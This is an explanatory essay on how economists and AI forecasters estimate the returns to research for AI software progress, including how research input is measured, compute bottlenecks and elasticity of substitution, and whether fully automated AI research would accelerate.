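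They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The model with testing assigned the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other model did, which is real but not overwhelming support for a record of this length. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 jump would fall in the data used for fitting. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would mostly have depended on which model happened to allow for larger jumps.

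The data for the US economy fail the same check, with a p-value of 0.13. When the researchers refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. So the data behind the best-known low estimates of r provide only weak evidence that the number of researchers, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, affects productivity at all, though other evidence may support such an effect.

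Passing the check does not establish cause and effect for Stockfish either, because people may submit more ideas and run more tests when a new technique looks exciting, as neural networks did in 2020. Progress would then be fast in busy periods partly because the ideas were good, and λ would look too high. If developers instead test more when improvements have become scarce, busy periods would coincide with slow progress and λ would look too low. Erdil and colleagues say that either bias is possible.

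Economists usually deal with this problem by looking for something that changes effort without affecting progress in any other way. For chess, it might be a large donation of computer time unrelated to how well the program was doing. Erdil and colleagues looked for a suitable variable with enough data and did not find one. The standard error of 0.15 covers only random variation, not this source of error. Even ignoring that error, an r of exactly one is just 1.2 standard errors above the estimate.

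## Is research input counted in people, money or tests?

Few fields have records as good as Stockfish's daily test counts, so analysts use whatever data they can find. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues count distinct paper authors in OpenAlex, a database of publications. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu assemble figures for research labour and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Economists who study whole countries often start from spending.

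Only the growth of an input affects r, not its size, so a count that always includes one researcher in ten gives the same r as a complete count. This helps because estimates of the number of AI researchers differ widely. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) cites about 20,000 authors of machine learning papers in 2019 and assumes 50,000 researchers at the start of 2025. Forethought puts the number of people doing AI software research of some kind at perhaps hundreds of thousands, most of whom do not work on the most advanced systems.

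Trouble starts when two measures of the same effort grow at different rates. If both grow steadily, the conversion is

r (new measure) = r (old measure) × g_old / g_new

where each g is a logarithmic growth rate, such as ln 1.23 for growth of 23% a year.

The Stockfish return of 0.83 is calculated with research input counted in tests, which grew by 23% a year. If the number of developers grew by only 10% a year, because each developer ran more and more tests, counting input in developers instead would give a return of about 1.8. The return would be above one as long as the number of developers grew by less than about 19% a year.

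Author counts give someone who adds a paragraph to one paper the same weight as someone who writes ten papers, and they omit researchers at companies that stop publishing. A company's staff list includes those researchers but omits outside researchers whose published work the company uses. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that became standard through research on image recognition. Patents can also serve as an input measure, but Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of filings even when research has not changed. Progress would then appear to hardly respond to research, and the estimate of λ would be far too low.

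### Narrow and broad counts

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues count only the authors of papers that OpenAlex tags with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". For each of the other fields they use a single tag. Their growth-rate ratios and the pace of progress in each field imply how fast the number of authors grew:

| Field | Period of the efficiency data | Implied growth in authors per year |
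|---|---|---|
| Computer vision with deep learning | 2012 to 2022 | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015 to 2019 | 58% |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1997 to 2018 | 9% |
| Linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | 8% |

Deep learning was still a minority method in computer vision in 2012. A researcher who had worked on vision for fifteen years and then switched to deep learning would enter this count as a new person. The count therefore probably grew faster than the number of people working on computer vision. If the broader group grew by 30% a year, the growth-rate ratio for computer vision would be 3.5 instead of 1.45.

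The effect can be large in a young field. Suppose 100 people work on a new technique within a wider field of 10,000. Their number grows by 60% a year, the rest of the field grows by 5% a year, and the efficiency of the software doubles every year. After five years there are about 1,050 specialists, which is 3.4 doublings, so the five doublings of efficiency imply a return of about 1.5. The wider field has grown by only 37%, or 0.45 of a doubling, which implies a return of 11. If these trends continued, specialists would eventually make up most of the wider field, and the broad count would give a return of about 2.2 for years ten to fifteen.

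The low and high ends of the published range for software come from counts of very different breadth. The computer vision estimate uses a narrow count, and the estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general uses a broad one. Swapping the two inputs gives the following growth-rate ratios:

| Output | Authors of deep-learning vision papers (89% a year) | US programming jobs and degrees (7% a year) |
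|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (152% a year) | 1.45 | 13.7 |
| Algorithms in general (28% a year) | 0.39 | 3.65 |

Neither 0.39 nor 13.7 is a credible estimate, since both clearly count the wrong people for the output. But the choice of input changes the answer more than ninefold, and the right choice for computer vision lies somewhere between the two columns.

Erdil and colleagues say that testing several inputs to find the one that best predicts progress is "often futile", because in many fields no input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. For the software fields where they have only an average rate of progress, they say they lack the data to compare inputs at all.

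How broadly to count researchers also depends on which of them AI would replace. Suppose progress in the made-up field depends equally on the number of specialists and the number of other researchers, so that research input is the square root of the product of the two. This combined input grows by about 30% a year, and the return on it is 2.7. If AI systems replaced only the specialists and the number of other researchers stayed the same, only half of that return would apply, or about 1.3. The narrow count's return of 1.5 is therefore too low for automating the whole field and slightly too high for automating only the specialists.

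### From people to payroll

Payroll is the number of staff multiplied by their average pay, so in logarithms its growth is the sum of the two growth rates. The conversion becomes

r per dollar = r per person × g_L / (g_L + g_w)

where g_L is growth in staff and g_w is growth in pay.

Each year, an imaginary laboratory triples its software output, increases its staff by 60% and raises average pay by 20%. The logarithmic growth rates are 1.10 for output, 0.47 for staff and 0.18 for pay, so payroll grows at 0.65. The return is 1.10/0.47, or 2.3, if input is counted in people, and 1.10/0.65, or 1.7, if it is counted in dollars of payroll.

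In this case both figures are above one. If output grew by 80% a year instead of tripling, the return would be 1.25 per person and 0.90 per dollar. From the same laboratory's history, an analyst counting people would report increasing returns and an analyst counting dollars would report diminishing returns.

Research budgets also pay for computing power. Suppose that computing makes up 60% of the imaginary laboratory's budget at the start of the year and that spending on it triples. With output tripling again, there are now four possible returns:

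| Research input | Growth in a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60% | 2.3 |
| Payroll | 92% | 1.7 |
| Payroll and computing together | 157% | 1.2 |
| Payroll and computing together, divided by average pay | 114% | 1.4 |

The last row may look odd, but it is how economists produced the best-known estimate for the US economy.

Whether headcount or payroll is the better measure depends on why pay rises. If companies are competing for the same people, the extra money buys no extra research and headcount is more accurate. But headcount misses the improvement when a company pays more to hire better researchers, while payroll picks up some of it. Erdil and colleagues add that dividing by wages may not fully solve the problem, citing Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the next researcher a growing field hires may be less productive than the average one it already employs.

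### The US economy

Because Bloom and colleagues could not count everyone whose ideas raise American productivity, they divided total public and private investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They call the result the effective number of researchers. The OECD explains that this is the number of scientists the money could employ if all of it were spent on hiring. It exceeds the headcount because some of the money buys equipment and materials.

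How research input is counted affects what constant research effort means. If wages rise by 2% a year, the budget must also grow by 2% a year to keep the effective number of researchers constant. The same number of people would then have more to spend on equipment each year.

The wage series could bias r in either direction. If researchers' pay rose faster than the average male graduate's, dividing by graduates' pay makes research input grow too fast and r come out too low. Falling equipment prices have the opposite effect, because a dollar buys far more computing power than it did in 1970, but dividing by wages counts it as less research. Erdil and colleagues also point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015.

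Both US estimates use this input. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one and got 0.32. Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 in their refit, but found no clear effect of research on productivity. The standard error of r in the refit was 17.4, and in theory it is infinite, because r is a ratio whose denominator could be close to zero given the data. Among the resampled versions of the data in which λ was positive, the standard error was only 0.056. Someone who already believes that research raises productivity can therefore be fairly confident that the return to research, measured this way, is far below one.

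### Is the input wrong?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the count of researchers almost entirely determines the result. Bloom and colleagues define ideas about computer chips so that a constant number of ideas per year makes chips improve at a steady percentage rate. Chips did improve at a steady percentage rate, so the number of ideas per year comes out constant. Since the number of researchers rose 18-fold, ideas per researcher must fall by a factor of 18.

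The same history shows rising research productivity if each idea is instead defined as adding a fixed number of transistors to a chip. The number of transistors on a chip was increasing by about 1.16 million times as many per year in 2014 as in 1971. Guzey and colleagues calculate that, under this definition, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it does not change r, because β is the same under both definitions when λ is set to one. If ideas are percentages, the 18-fold fall gives the β of 0.21 already found for chips. If ideas are fixed numbers of transistors, the 64,000-fold rise gives φ = ln 64,000 / ln 1,160,000 = 0.79. Since β = 1 − φ, β is again 0.21, and r is about 4.8 in both cases.

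The objection is stronger for medicine. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved, because life expectancy has grown by a roughly constant number of years rather than a constant percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculate that between 1975 and 2006 research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 if an idea is a percentage gain in life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. Taking a logarithm changes the shape of output growth, so here even r depends on the choice of scale. Erdil and colleagues suggest using a scale on which exponential growth in research eventually produces exponential growth in output.

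Guzey and colleagues also object to the data on inputs. In Erdil and colleagues' summary of this objection, the findings, particularly those for chips, do not hold under other reasonable measures of research. Erdil and colleagues think the criticism mostly applies to the US economy too, and that their own failure to find a clear effect of research strengthens it.

That failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because research and productivity rose together so steadily that a test would often miss a real effect.

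Errors in measuring research input would also have to be large to explain the low American return. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity rose about 2.5-fold and measured research input about 27-fold. The ratio of their growth rates would be one only if true research input had also risen about 2.5-fold, which would mean the measure overstates its growth by a factor of about 11. Poor wage data could explain part of such an error, but hardly all of it.

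A more fundamental mistake is possible. Most of the investment might have little to do with productivity, or productivity might be a bad measure of ideas, as Guzey and colleagues believe. Bloom and colleagues knew that matching research to results was difficult. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they could not work out whose research to count. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

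How broadly a study defines output also matters. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist working a century or two ago would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes instead of transistors. Each of these could run out of improvements while invention as a whole became easier, because new technologies kept replacing old ones. Similarly, an estimate of returns for one kind of AI system measures how hard that system is to improve and leaves out the chance that researchers will find a better kind.

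### How *GATE* converts people into dollars

*GATE* measures research input in dollars. For software, Epoch AI starts from a return "on the order of 1.25", taken from Erdil and colleagues. Those estimates measure input in authors and tests, so 1.25 does not apply directly to dollars. The model's appendix shows that Epoch AI does not use it that way.

It first takes a λ of 0.4 for labour, based on Stockfish, and divides it by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. It then multiplies the 0.4 by 0.35, its estimate of how much research labour rises, in percent, when spending rises by 1%. The exponent on spending is therefore 0.14, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

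A^(−0.32) × (dollars per year)^0.14

The return per dollar is 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, which equals 1.25 × 0.35.

Epoch AI derives β by dividing 0.4 by 1.25, but runs the model with 0.14. The two numbers are consistent, because 0.4 applies to labour and 0.14 to money. Dividing 0.14 by 1.25 instead would have been an error, and would have made β about 0.11. After ten doublings of software with constant spending, progress would then run at 46% of its original pace, compared with 11% under the β that Epoch AI uses.

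The appendix contains a misprint. Its table of software parameters gives the default exponent on spending as 0.0625, which is below the stated range of 0.14 to 1. The text and the calculation of the constant that sets the overall speed both use 0.14. The default and the lower end of the range are probably swapped in the table.

Some of the figures in this calculation are more doubtful than the arithmetic. Epoch AI describes the 0.4 as the return to human labour on Stockfish, but the data are counts of tests. The 1.25 is a rough summary of several fields, so β combines a λ from chess with a return from elsewhere. Using Stockfish's own β of 0.48 would make the return per dollar about 0.29.

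The conversion factor of 0.35 matters most. Epoch AI considers values from 0.25 to 1. With a labour return of 1.25, that range gives returns per dollar from 0.31 to 1.25, and the return reaches one only if the factor is at least 0.8. The factor in the imaginary laboratory was 0.72, but that number came from past growth in staff and pay, while Epoch AI's factor is meant to describe how labour responds to extra money. Pay that rises for other reasons, such as general economic growth, affects the historical factor but not the response to a bigger budget.

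The initial budget in *GATE* covers only the salaries of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year. One heading in the appendix gives $10 billion, but the calculations use $5 billion. Epoch AI counts only salaries on the grounds that researchers' effort currently drives most improvements in algorithms. A user who enters a laboratory's full research budget, including computing power, is using a different input from the one behind the model's default values.

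A return of 0.44 per dollar also does not imply that automated research would slow down. The factor of 0.35 describes how much human labour more money can buy. If an AI researcher becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware supplies twice the labour without any hiring. The return on labour, 1.25, is closer to the measure the threshold requires, although it does not establish what happens when computing power is fixed.

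### Software compared with hardware

Forethought gives a return of 1 to 4 for software and 5 to 7 for computer hardware. Both figures are for a doubling of cumulative input, but Forethought measures software input as research effort, estimated from numbers of people, and hardware input as money.

Converting the hardware and software returns to the same unit probably widens the gap between them. When pay rises, spending grows faster than staff, so a return per dollar is lower than a return per person. If employment in hardware research grew by 4% a year and pay by 2%, the hardware return would be about 7.5 to 10.5 per person. Converting the software return to dollars instead, using the imaginary laboratory's factor of 0.72, gives about 0.7 to 2.9. The change of unit alone moves the bottom of the software range below one. The gap could narrow if hardware companies' spending on equipment grew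 much more slowly than their payrolls.

The claim that hardware has had higher returns than software still holds when the units change, but the size of the difference does not mean much. The outputs differ too. Hardware returns are based on the falling cost of a computation, which also depends on how many chips manufacturers produce and how much profit they take.

In *GATE*, Epoch AI takes a hardware return of 5.2 from an earlier report by Tom Davidson and converts it in the same way as the software return, to about 1.8 per dollar. That is correct if the 5.2 is a return on labour. If it is already a return on spending, like Forethought's 5 to 7, Epoch AI has converted it twice and the figure should have stayed at 5.2. The appendix gives the source only as data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, without specifying whether the input is people or money.

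### Research done by AI

Counts of authors and employees leave out work done by AI systems. If AI does a share s of a laboratory's research, measured by how much human work it would take to replace, the laboratory's total labour is

people / (1 − s)

At s = 0.5 the total is twice the number of people. Forethought makes a similar calculation for a later stage, when AI can do 95% of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining 5%, which get 20 times as much human effort as before.

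If AI does a constant share of the research work, counting only staff does not affect r, because total labour grows at the same rate as headcount. If AI's share is rising, headcount grows more slowly than total labour, and the estimate of r is too high. For example, if AI's share of the work in the imaginary laboratory rises from zero to half in two years, total labour grows by 126% a year instead of 60%, and r falls from 2.3 to 1.3. If the share rose to about 72% over the same period, r would fall to one.

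The correction is much smaller over a longer period. If the laboratory's data covered ten years and AI's share rose to half only at the end, the return would fall from 2.3 to 2.0. Published estimates that rely on older data, such as the computer vision figures, which end in 2022, need little adjustment. An estimate based on laboratory staff in 2025 and 2026 could be badly wrong.

Measuring input in money captures some of this labour, because the computing bill includes the cost of running AI systems. But the price of AI work has been falling, so spending on it grows more slowly than the amount of work it buys. Adding the computing bill to payroll also mixes AI labour with the computing power used for experiments, and company accounts rarely separate the two.

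Estimating s is hard. Forethought reported in 2025 that several AI researchers felt a coding assistant had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. If programming took half their time and the mix of tasks stayed the same, their total output would rise by only a third, which corresponds to an s of 0.25. This estimate relies on the impressions of a few people, and the tools have improved considerably since.

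Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tested whether six models could replace an employee, using real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so counting each running copy of a model as another researcher would be wrong. But a system that cannot do a whole job may still do half the work in it. Because Epoch AI is a research institute and does not train leading models, the test also does not show what share of the research AI now does at laboratories that do. An analyst would need that share for several successive years to correct r.

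## What return remains when computing power is fixed?

AI laboratories have been hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time, and both have improved their software. If software research were fully automated while computing power stayed fixed, only the labour input would grow.

The usual way to separate the two inputs is to write research input as a weighted product of labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

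E = L^α · C^(1−α)

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. α (alpha) is the weight of labour and lies between zero and one. With α = 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles research input, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41%. Putting the product into Jones's equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · L^(αλ) · C^((1−α)λ)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A and C stays constant. The exponent on A is then αλ − β instead of λ − β, so the number to compare with one is

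labour-only return = αλ/β = α · r

In the worked example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), Forethought's α of 0.5 cuts the return from 2.4 to 1.2. Progress still accelerates, but only slightly, with each doubling of software taking 97% as long as the last. The figure would be 78% if computing power had grown in step with the number of researchers. Software has to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles, compared with about three times if both inputs grew.

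The labour-only return exceeds one only if labour's weight, α, is greater than 1/r. This means α must be at least 0.42 if r is 2.4, and at least 0.71 if r is 1.4, as in computer vision. If r is below one, no weight is high enough.

A laboratory also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. This split matters only while it is changing, because a constant split changes the constant in front of the equation and not the return. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. During such a shift, AI labour grows much faster than it would from better software alone. This extra growth is temporary because the share cannot exceed 100%, and it leaves fewer chips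 for experiments.

### Dividing by the growth of staff alone

Many published returns divide the growth of software by the growth in the number of people. If software, labour and computing power all grow steadily, their logarithmic growth rates satisfy

g_A = r · [α·g_L + (1−α)·g_C]

Dividing g_A by g_L alone credits people with everything the extra chips contributed. The correction is

labour-only return = (g_A / g_L) × α·g_L / [α·g_L + (1−α)·g_C]

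The last fraction is the share of the growth in research input that came from labour. When computing power grows faster than staff, this share is smaller than α, so multiplying the simple ratio by α still gives too high a return.

Greenblatt's estimate for language models shows how much this can matter. Staff numbers were roughly tripling each year, but Greenblatt guessed that research labour was growing only 1.6-fold, after allowing for falling average quality and for people working in parallel. Computing power was growing fourfold a year. Greenblatt also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing power a weight of 0.4 (the base-10 logarithm of 2.5) and leaves 0.6 for labour.

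In logarithms, labour grew by 0.47 a year and computing power by 1.39, so their weighted average is 0.84. Greenblatt thought that software was improving three- to fourfold a year, which gives these returns:

| Yearly improvement in software | Divided by growth of labour | Divided by growth of combined input (r) | Labour-only return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
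| 4-fold | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.99 |

The same data can therefore give a return far above the threshold or slightly below it. Labour supplied only about a third of the growth in research input, so holding computing power fixed removes about two thirds of the apparent return to labour.

Greenblatt's headline figure matches the 2.3 in the top row only by coincidence. Greenblatt assumed a 3.5-fold improvement and wrote it as a constant times 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, which makes the constant 1.52. Doubling labour multiplies the result by 2^0.6, which also happens to be 1.52, and 1.52 × 1.52 is 2.3. Because 2.3 is above two, doubling labour seemed to more than double software.

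However, the constant depends on the length of the period. With the same growth rates, the method gives 1.9 over six months, which is below the dividing line of two, and 3.5 over two years. A participant in the online discussion noticed this, used the ratio of growth rates instead and got a labour-only return of 0.9. Greenblatt agreed with the correction, but the result still leaves out how much research labour a doubling of efficiency provides, which Greenblatt had initially estimated at 1.1 doublings.

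Greenblatt also gave a pessimistic figure of 1.56, for the case where researchers with a tenth of the computing power work three times more slowly. This slightly different assumption lowers the weight of labour from 0.6 to 0.52. Greenblatt's own formula gives about 2.0 for this case, so the 1.56 seems to contain an arithmetic error as well. The corrected method gives a labour-only return of 0.72.

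### Estimates that use laboratory data

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make the same correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate that since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's computing power has grown by 1.3 a year in logarithms and its staff by 0.85, while the efficiency of language models has grown by 1.1. They give computing power a weight of 0.67. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone would give a return of 1.3, while dividing it by growth in combined input gives 0.96. Multiplying 0.96 by labour's weight of 0.33 gives a labour-only return of 0.32.

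Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates of λ/β should be divided by three, which puts them below one. Their central estimate for language models based on paper counts falls from 1.89, the figure Tadepalli lists, to 0.63. Dividing by three is right if the number of papers tracks total research input, including both people and chips. If it tracks only people, the estimates should be reduced further, because labour accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in OpenAI's research input.

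Tadepalli's published efficiency return of 1.07 is efficiency growth of 0.92 divided by staff growth of 0.86. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out any bottleneck from experiments. If experiments had half the weight and their computing power grew as fast as OpenAI's, the efficiency return would fall to about 0.43 and the return to capability would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. For the efficiency return to stay above the threshold of one, labour would need about 96% of the weight, leaving about 4% for experiments.

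For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software, staff and computing power all triple each year. Because both inputs grow at the same rate as software, r is one whatever their weights. The labour-only return equals labour's weight, α, so it is always below one.

### How much weight does labour deserve?

Nobody has measured α directly. The available values come from asking researchers, from company spending, or from assumption. The table applies four of them to the worked example.

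| Basis | α | Labour-only return if r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers said a tenth of the computing power would slow progress by 40% | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| Greenblatt's guess that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Forethought's assumption | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill's estimate from shares of research spending | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Forethought reports that the answer in the top row comes from interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of fast AI progress. The answer implies a weight α of 0.78 only if λ is one, because an answer about the pace of progress gives the exponent on computing power, (1−α)λ, rather than α itself. If λ is 0.6, the same answer implies an α of 0.63 and a labour-only return of 1.5.

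The argument from spending is that a company trying to keep costs down will shift money between staff and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its weight. Cunningham and colleagues add that if a company misjudges the balance, its spending still shows what it believes. But a company may be unable to hire good researchers quickly enough, or may pay less per chip for large orders. In either case, the shares no longer equal the weights.

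The weighted product also implies that these shares never change. If chips become much cheaper, the laboratory buys just enough more to keep spending the same share of its budget on them. Real laboratories may not behave that way, and small departures from this behavior have large effects on the return.

### Good and poor substitutes

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising laboratory will use σ% more computing power per researcher. At σ = 0 it keeps computing power per researcher fixed whatever the prices. At σ = 1 it behaves as it would under the weighted product, and at higher σ it switches more readily.

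The general formula is

E = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

ρ (rho) is negative if σ is below one and positive if σ is above one. As labour grows without limit on fixed hardware, there are three possible outcomes:

| Substitution | Labour-only return in the long run | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (σ below 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | αλ/β | 1.2 |
| Good (σ above 1) | λ/β | 2.4 |

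If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, the fixed computing power sets a ceiling on research input, and adding AI researchers eventually contributes almost nothing. Acceleration would then require software to become easier to improve as it advances. If they are good substitutes, labour can replace nearly all experiments, so the return rises to the full r.

The change around σ = 1 is gradual, although the previous table makes it look abrupt. The next table shows the labour-only return in the worked example after labour has grown tenfold and a thousandfold. In every column, the two inputs start with equal weight.

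| Research labour compared with the start | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on how fast software progress could become with fixed computing power. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2 (σ = 0.83), the limit is 32 times the current pace, even with unlimited labour. With a ρ of −0.4, the limit is about six times the current pace. These figures assume that the pace of progress is proportional to research input (λ = 1). If λ is 0.6, the limit of 32 falls to 8.

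Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and argues that within this range the bottleneck makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold is too high for judging whether progress accelerates. With a ρ of −0.2, the labour-only return in the worked example drops below one once labour has grown a little over fivefold. After labour has grown a thousandfold, progress would be about ten times as fast as today, compared with 32 times under the weighted product, but already slowing down.

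### When σ is mistaken for ρ

The parameters σ and ρ are easy to confuse. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the US economy and put the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. In an online discussion of Forethought's work, a reader had to point out that this range is for σ, not ρ. The corresponding range for ρ is −1.22 to −0.15.

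Misreading the range of 0.45 to 0.87 as ρ instead of σ reverses the conclusion. A σ in this range means that capital and labour are poor substitutes, and the corresponding ceilings on the pace of progress run from about 1.8 to about 100 times the current pace. If the same numbers were ρ, σ would be between 1.8 and 7.7, capital and labour would be good substitutes, and there would be no ceiling.

Even if we read the data correctly, we may not learn much about AI from them. Forethought points out that the data often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In one survey Forethought cites, AI researchers guessed that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of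 the median one.

Forethought also argues that substitution becomes easier over time, as companies reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers might do this in weeks instead of decades. This is plausible, but evidence from the wider economy supports it less than Forethought suggests. The range that Knoblach and colleagues report is already long-run, and they reject a σ of one throughout their analysis.

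Tadepalli also uses the letter σ, with a central value of 0.61, but for how well research tasks can replace one another. A laboratory could find it hard to make up for a missing task and easy to make up for missing chips, or the reverse, so Tadepalli's value cannot be used as an estimate of how well other inputs can replace chips.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their 27 observations each cover one of the four companies in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. They then asked how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

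Chips became far cheaper, and the companies' computing power per employee rose by even more in proportion. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this evidence, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and the full r applies in the long run.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing computer operations with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The companies did little to replace them with staff, and the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ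 makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that extra labour adds almost nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The version that counts operations has better data. But if that version were correct, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. They also warn that they had to guess many of the wages, that the sample is small, and that something else may have driven both prices and purchases.

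Another weakness of the estimate based on large experiments is its assumed split of computing power. Whitfill and Wu had only one report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, so they assumed that every company's research computing power was always one third of its training computing power. This makes the number of large experiments the same in every year, so the low σ depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies a very different ratio, with experiments taking 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

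The estimate based on operations is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar, and most are, but σ falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently, which would make labour and computing power poor substitutes in this version too. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in 2026.

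### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Researchers need chips only because they need to run experiments. Forethought argues that when software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. Both inputs then grow after automation.

Under the weighted product, this argument cannot move the return across the threshold of one, provided that software keeps reducing the computing power needed per experiment at the same rate as before. Better software did this in the past too, so the historical data already include the benefit. In Greenblatt's example, software improved threefold a year and chips fourfold, so the number of experiments that could be run grew 12-fold. Counting experiments instead of operations lowers r from 1.3 to 0.86. With experiments as an input, both inputs grow after automation, so the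 whole 0.86 applies instead of 60% of 1.3, or 0.78, and both figures are below one.

Forethought's point matters more if labour and experiments are poor substitutes, because a fixed number of experiments would then limit research however much labour was added. If the number of experiments keeps growing, that limit is no longer fixed.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software does not allow more of them if the largest models use all the available hardware. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress has continued over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk. Cunningham and colleagues cite more recent growth rates of about 3.3-fold a year for the world's AI computing capacity and four- to fivefold for the computing power used to train notable models. At those rates, the number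 of the largest runs that all the world's chips could support still falls by a sixth to a third each year, although the two figures cover different periods.

This changes the historical return as well as the forecast. If the number of large experiments stayed flat, they cannot have contributed to the growth in research input, and labour deserves the credit after all. The table shows Greenblatt's example, with a threefold yearly improvement in software, under each way of counting experiments:

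| Experimental input | Past growth per year | r | After automation on fixed chips | Return that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer operations | 4-fold | 1.3 | Constant | 0.79 |
| Experiments at a given capability | 12-fold | 0.86 | Grows with software | 0.86 |
| Experiments near the largest scale | None | 3.9 | Constant | 2.3 |

So dividing by staff growth alone gives the right answer if large experiments are the input and their number has not changed, but only if σ is one. It is a mistake if chips are the input. If σ were close to zero, as Whitfill and Wu found for large experiments, a fixed number of experiments would have kept research input flat however many people the companies hired, and progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Forethought takes the lack of a slowdown as evidence that large experiments are not a strict requirement.

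Some of what analysts count as software progress may also have depended on growing hardware, which allowed bigger training runs. Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

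If labour grows 1.6-fold a year and the number of large experiments stays flat, 2.5-fold annual progress implies a labour-only return of about 1.9, while the small-scale figure of 1.5-fold implies about 0.86. So if progress on fixed hardware would be closer to the small-scale figure, the return is below one even on the count of experiments most favourable to labour. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have concentrated on large-scale algorithms because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

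Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI systems replacing some of the people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

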